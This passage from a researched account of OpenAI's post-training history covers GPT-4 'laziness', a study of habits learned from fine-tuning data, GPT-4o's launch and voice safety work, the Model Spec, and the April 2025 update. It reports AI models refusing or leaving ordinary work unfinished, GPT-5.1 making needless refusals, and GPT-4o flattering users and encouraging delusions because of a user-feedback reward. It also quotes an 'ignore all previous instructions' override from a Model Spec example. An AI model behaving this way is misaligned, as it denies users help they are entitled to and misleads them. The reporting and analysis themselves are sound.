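Meanwhile, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that it had begun to refuse some requests or to tell people how to do the work themselves. When the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked for a list of upcoming dates, it first suggested he use a different tool. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that many of the complaints were about unfinished code.

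OpenAI replied on X on 8 December, in posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". It added that the model had not changed itself since then, and that differences in behaviour could be subtle and affect only some prompts, so customers and employees might take a long time to notice them.

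Some users guessed that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December. One developer found that its answers were 5 percent shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May, but Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea unproven. The idea also fits poorly with complaints that began in November. In February 2024 Altman wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

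The evidence for laziness is weaker than the evidence for the changes between March and June, because it is mostly individual users' reports. OpenAI did concede in its reply that an update can make some answers worse without the company intending it or noticing at once. Chance may also play a part. An OpenAI developer known as Roon later said that a model's personality can shift from one training run to the next even with the same data, according to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*.

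### Tracing odd behaviour to the training data

Kapoor suggested, in discussing primes, that a model can pick up a habit from an accident in its fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of explanation on newer models. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, co-wrote the paper. Developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, or "chunks", each meant to teach one behaviour. The model may also learn to treat incidental features of a chunk, such as its wording or layout, as signals for that behaviour.

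The researchers needed a model with public training data to trace such habits to their source, so they used Tülu 3, an assistant that Lambert and colleagues had built on an open model from Meta. For each faulty answer, the researchers' tool finds training examples with similar answers, then counts the features their prompts share. For instance, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one set of coding exercises.

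Another block taught Tülu 3 to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of its examples were about inventions, including a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. After this training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. To find the cause, Murray and colleagues trained versions on different mixtures of data. The false denials became less common when they removed examples of this kind or added questions about real inventors with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims.

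Schulman had recalled that about 30 examples were enough to teach an early ChatGPT model what it could not do. This tendency to generalise from a few examples can also cause errors. Tülu 3 was trained on about 940,000 prompts, 220 of which taught it that the research institute Ai2 had made it. It then sometimes attributed other companies' models to Ai2 as well.

The researchers also searched for misplaced behaviour in commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. A search for needless refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced 75 final results, all of them real cases, including a refusal to answer a genuine question about the Holocaust. That figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5.1 refuses ordinary requests, because the search kept the prompts that produced the worst answers. The failures often persisted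 when the prompts were reworded, and the researchers could not trace them to a cause without the companies' data.

Their tracing covered only supervised fine-tuning data and single exchanges. Their experiments with different mixtures did not include a full round of reinforcement learning, which can weaken or strengthen a habit learned earlier.

One result closely resembles GPT-4's behaviour in June 2023. Tülu 3's training data included exercises in extracting information from a text, which had a distinctive layout and very short answers. Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70 percent fewer tokens on average, often replying with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2, which was not trained on that data, changed very little. Training on similar short answers could have made GPT-4 stop showing its working,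 but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check.

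## GPT-4o and Zoph's departure, 2024

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 in a live broadcast led by Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. Murati presented the model as "a huge step forward when it comes to the ease of use", as Good Morning America reported, and said that free users would get it too. She then called on two research leads, Mark Chen and Barret Zoph, to demonstrate it.

### The demonstrations

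Chen went first, according to Coconote's transcript of the broadcast, *New GPT-40 Launch Announcement*. He told ChatGPT that he was nervous and panted into his phone, and it told him to slow down, saying he was not a vacuum cleaner. He then asked it to tell Zoph a bedtime story about robots and love, and kept interrupting to ask for more drama, a robotic voice and finally a sung ending.

In *OpenAI CTO's Video Introducing ChatGPT 4o*, Newman notes that Zoph took over for the mathematics. He asked the model for hints on solving an equation he was about to write down, but not the solution. The model said it could see the equation when he had not yet shown it. After he pointed the camera at 3x + 1 = 4, it led him through subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. He also had it explain a program and a temperature chart on his computer. When he sent a selfie and asked what emotions it showed, the model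 described a wooden surface from a picture he had sent earlier. "I'm not actually a table," Zoph said, and on the second try it described a cheerful man with a big smile. Murati and Chen had also used it as an interpreter between Italian and English.

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's Voice Mode used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. With GPT-4, this took 5.4 seconds on average. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received only a transcript, so it had no information about tone or background noise, and it could not produce laughter or singing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained one neural network on text, images and sound together. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives its average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds, about the same as a person's in conversation. The model matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous best, on English text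 and code at half the price to developers.

On launch day, OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image input and text output, but not the voice it had shown. The company was still working on the voice, including its "usability via post-training".

### Post-training a model that speaks

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, explains what that work involved. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally began imitating the user's voice, a problem with no counterpart in text. OpenAI does not explain why this happened, but a likely reason is the one that made GPT-3 answer a request with more requests. A model trained to continue recordings learns that either speaker may talk next, and that objective does not specify which voice belongs to the assistant.

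To keep GPT-4o from speaking in other voices, OpenAI put a sample of an approved voice in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and used that voice in every example answer in the audio post-training data. A separate classifier checks the audio as the model speaks and cuts off any output in another voice. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier detected every meaningful deviation. False alarms, which interrupt a conversation unnecessarily, made up about 4 percent of its alarms in English and 5 percent in other languages.

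OpenAI dealt with other problems by training the model to make new kinds of refusals. Someone could play it a recording of a stranger and ask who was speaking, so OpenAI trained it not to identify people by voice. It was still supposed to answer when the words revealed their source, so if anyone recited "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln. OpenAI also trained it to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to hedge on questions that might be, such as what accent the speaker has.

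| Correct behaviour in OpenAI's tests | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifying the speaker of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Refusing or hedging on a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

GPT-4o improved on both of the first two tests, so it had not simply become more cautious. It still failed 17 percent of the questions about quotations.

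The refusals OpenAI taught GPT-4o in text mostly carried over to speech without separate training. OpenAI checked this by converting its written safety tests into audio and grading transcripts of the spoken replies. The model avoided unsafe answers 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in audio, and it answered harmless requests 81 percent of the time in text and 82 percent in audio.

These tests used synthetic speech, which is cleaner than speech recorded in a noisy place. OpenAI acknowledged that background noise, cross-talk and unusual intonation might change the model's behaviour, and it had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety training. OpenAI also post-trained the model on a diverse set of voices and, to check whether it treated accents equally, tested it with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. The model was only slightly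 less accurate with these than with OpenAI's preset voices.

GPT-4o sang at its launch. For the first test release, OpenAI worried about copyrighted music, so it built filters to block musical output and instructed the model not to sing at all.

### Zoph's credit on GPT-4o

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o list Barret Zoph and John Schulman as "Post-training organization leads" and, separately, Liam Fedus and Luke Metz as "Post-training leads" for language. Alexander Kirillov, James Betker and Yu Zhang led audio post-training, and three others led the human data work.

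Zoph's title on GPT-4 had been "Overall training lead". The new wording suggests that by 2024 he was managing the people who ran the training more than running it himself. He is also one of 24 people listed under "Additional Leadership", along with Altman and Murati, and is listed among those who wrote the launch post and produced the demonstrations.

### The Model Spec

Five days before the launch, OpenAI published its first general rules for model behaviour. Until then, outsiders could not easily tell whether an answer they disliked reflected a policy or was an accident. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes a draft with three layers. The first sets out broad objectives, which are to assist developers and users, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI. The second contains rules, such as complying with the law, protecting privacy and not providing hazardous information.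 The third consists of defaults, which guide the model when objectives conflict.

One of the rules is to follow the "chain of command", which means that a developer's instructions take precedence over a user's, within the limits of the other rules. In OpenAI's example, a developer has set the model up as a mathematics tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. A pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The ideal reply still gives only hints.

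Several of the draft's defaults address faults that OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT in 2022. The model should ask a clarifying question when a request is very unclear, express uncertainty, and be "thorough but efficient". The draft also tries to limit over-refusal. The model should decline to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI treats that deception as misuse by the person, which its usage policies cover, rather than as an error by the model.

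OpenAI most wanted comments on the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model states the scientific consensus. When the user repeats the claim, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and the draft marks a firmer correction as worse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised the question of whether a model has a duty not to reinforce misinformation. The example also shows that respecting a user's opinion can be close to giving in to it.

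OpenAI intended the document as guidance for the researchers and trainers who worked on RLHF, so the post-training team would apply it but did not necessarily write it. The announcement names no authors, and no known public account credits Zoph with a part in it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which dozens of employees have contributed text and anyone at the company can propose changes. When OpenAI revised the rules in February 2025, Joanne Jang of its model behaviour team explained them to The Verge.

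### The dispute over safety testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date. Its sources said the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and had fitted the tests into a single week. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut any corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days, and that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

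The tests came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for measuring whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. It covered cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The highest rating in any category became the model's overall rating, and OpenAI could release a model only if that rating was medium or lower. The launch page's scorecard, dated 8 May, rates GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in every other category.

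In the August system card, OpenAI kept the medium rating and described it as borderline. It had compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. In spoken form, it was less persuasive than people.

Other testing took much longer than a week. More than 100 outside experts tested successive versions from early March to late June, partly after the text release. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also made their assessments after that release. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks autonomously, and Apollo thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The newspapers' sources were complaining about the Preparedness tests, so none of this refutes them. OpenAI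 says it ran those tests throughout development with "a final sweep before model launch", which could well have taken only a week.

The credits list Tejal Patwardhan as the lead for preparedness, Johannes Heidecke for safety, Saachi Jain for audio safety and Troy Peterson for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find harmful behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the ratings. Zoph is not listed among the contributors to preparedness, safety and policy or to the system card. He was one of the company's research leaders at the time, but the credits contain no evidence that he set the launch date or decided how long the tests should take.

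### The departures of August and September

Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI does not seem to have announced when Zoph became sole head of post-training, but if he and Schulman shared the role until August, Zoph held it alone for about seven weeks. In practice the change may have come earlier, because Schulman had also become scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work in May, after Jan Leike resigned.

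Zoph's last major credit at OpenAI was for o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and first released in preview on 12 September. OpenAI lists "Barret Zoph (organization)" under executive leadership, with Altman, Murati and five others. Chen and Tal Broda have the same word after their names. OpenAI doesn't define it, but it resembles Zoph's "organization" title on GPT-4o and suggests responsibility for teams and staff. Zoph isn't among the people credited with leading the reasoning research, who include Fedus, Chen and Jakub Pachocki.

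On 25 September Murati announced that she was leaving. Within hours Zoph and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced that they were leaving too. Zoph posted his note to colleagues on X, and Maginative (2024) reproduced its opening. He recalled that he "got to join right before ChatGPT" and had helped build the post-training team from scratch with Schulman and others. He was grateful for the chance to run the team and help ChatGPT grow. He called leaving a very difficult, personal decision about the next phase of his career, and wrote that it felt like "a natural point" to look for new opportunities. He thanked Altman, Greg Brockman and above all McGrew, his manager. He wrote that the team had many talented leaders and was in good hands, and that he was optimistic about OpenAI and would be rooting for everyone there. He didn't mention safety or any disagreement in the note.

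Altman told staff that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably", and that Murati's timing had made it sensible to announce all three departures at once. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion and considering a new corporate structure, so a coordinated handover also suited the company. Altman's statement and Zoph's note agree, but people write such messages to part on good terms.

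Chen became senior vice president of research and took charge of the research organisation together with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Fedus succeeded Zoph as vice president for post-training and left in March 2025 to found a company.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI continued to post-train GPT-4o after Zoph left. On 25 April 2025, seven months after his farewell note, it finished releasing an update that made the model very eager to please. Users posted examples in which it praised obviously bad ideas and encouraged people's anger or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Wikipedia's article *GPT-4o* attributes the reversal to "excessive sycophancy".

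In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the effect worse.

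A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let w be the share of the total reward that comes from user feedback:

total = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_user

Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the user score, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but loses by 0.60 to 0.75 when w is 0.5. The order flips when w passes about 0.36, even though the individual scores stay the same. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely in every conversation where the same trade-off arises.

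OpenAI's checks missed the problem because its numerical tests did not measure it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

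OpenAI had already instructed models not to be sycophantic in its February 2025 Model Spec, but none of the tests required before release checked for sycophancy. The company promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions. In 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and listed sycophancy among the faults it measures separately.

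OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most users' menus when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many objected. According to the Wikipedia article *GPT-4o*, some preferred its warmth to the tone of GPT-5, which they compared to an "overworked secretary". Altman brought it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had seen early signs of such attachment in 2024, when people testing GPT-4o's voice said things to it like "This is our last day together."

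### Zoph's later posts

Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati and was its chief technology officer until January 2026, when he returned to OpenAI with Metz and Sam Schoenholz (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*, 2026). He reported to the executive Fidji Simo and soon took charge of sales to businesses. He left again in June (The Verge, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, 2026) and in August announced his current job at Google DeepMind.
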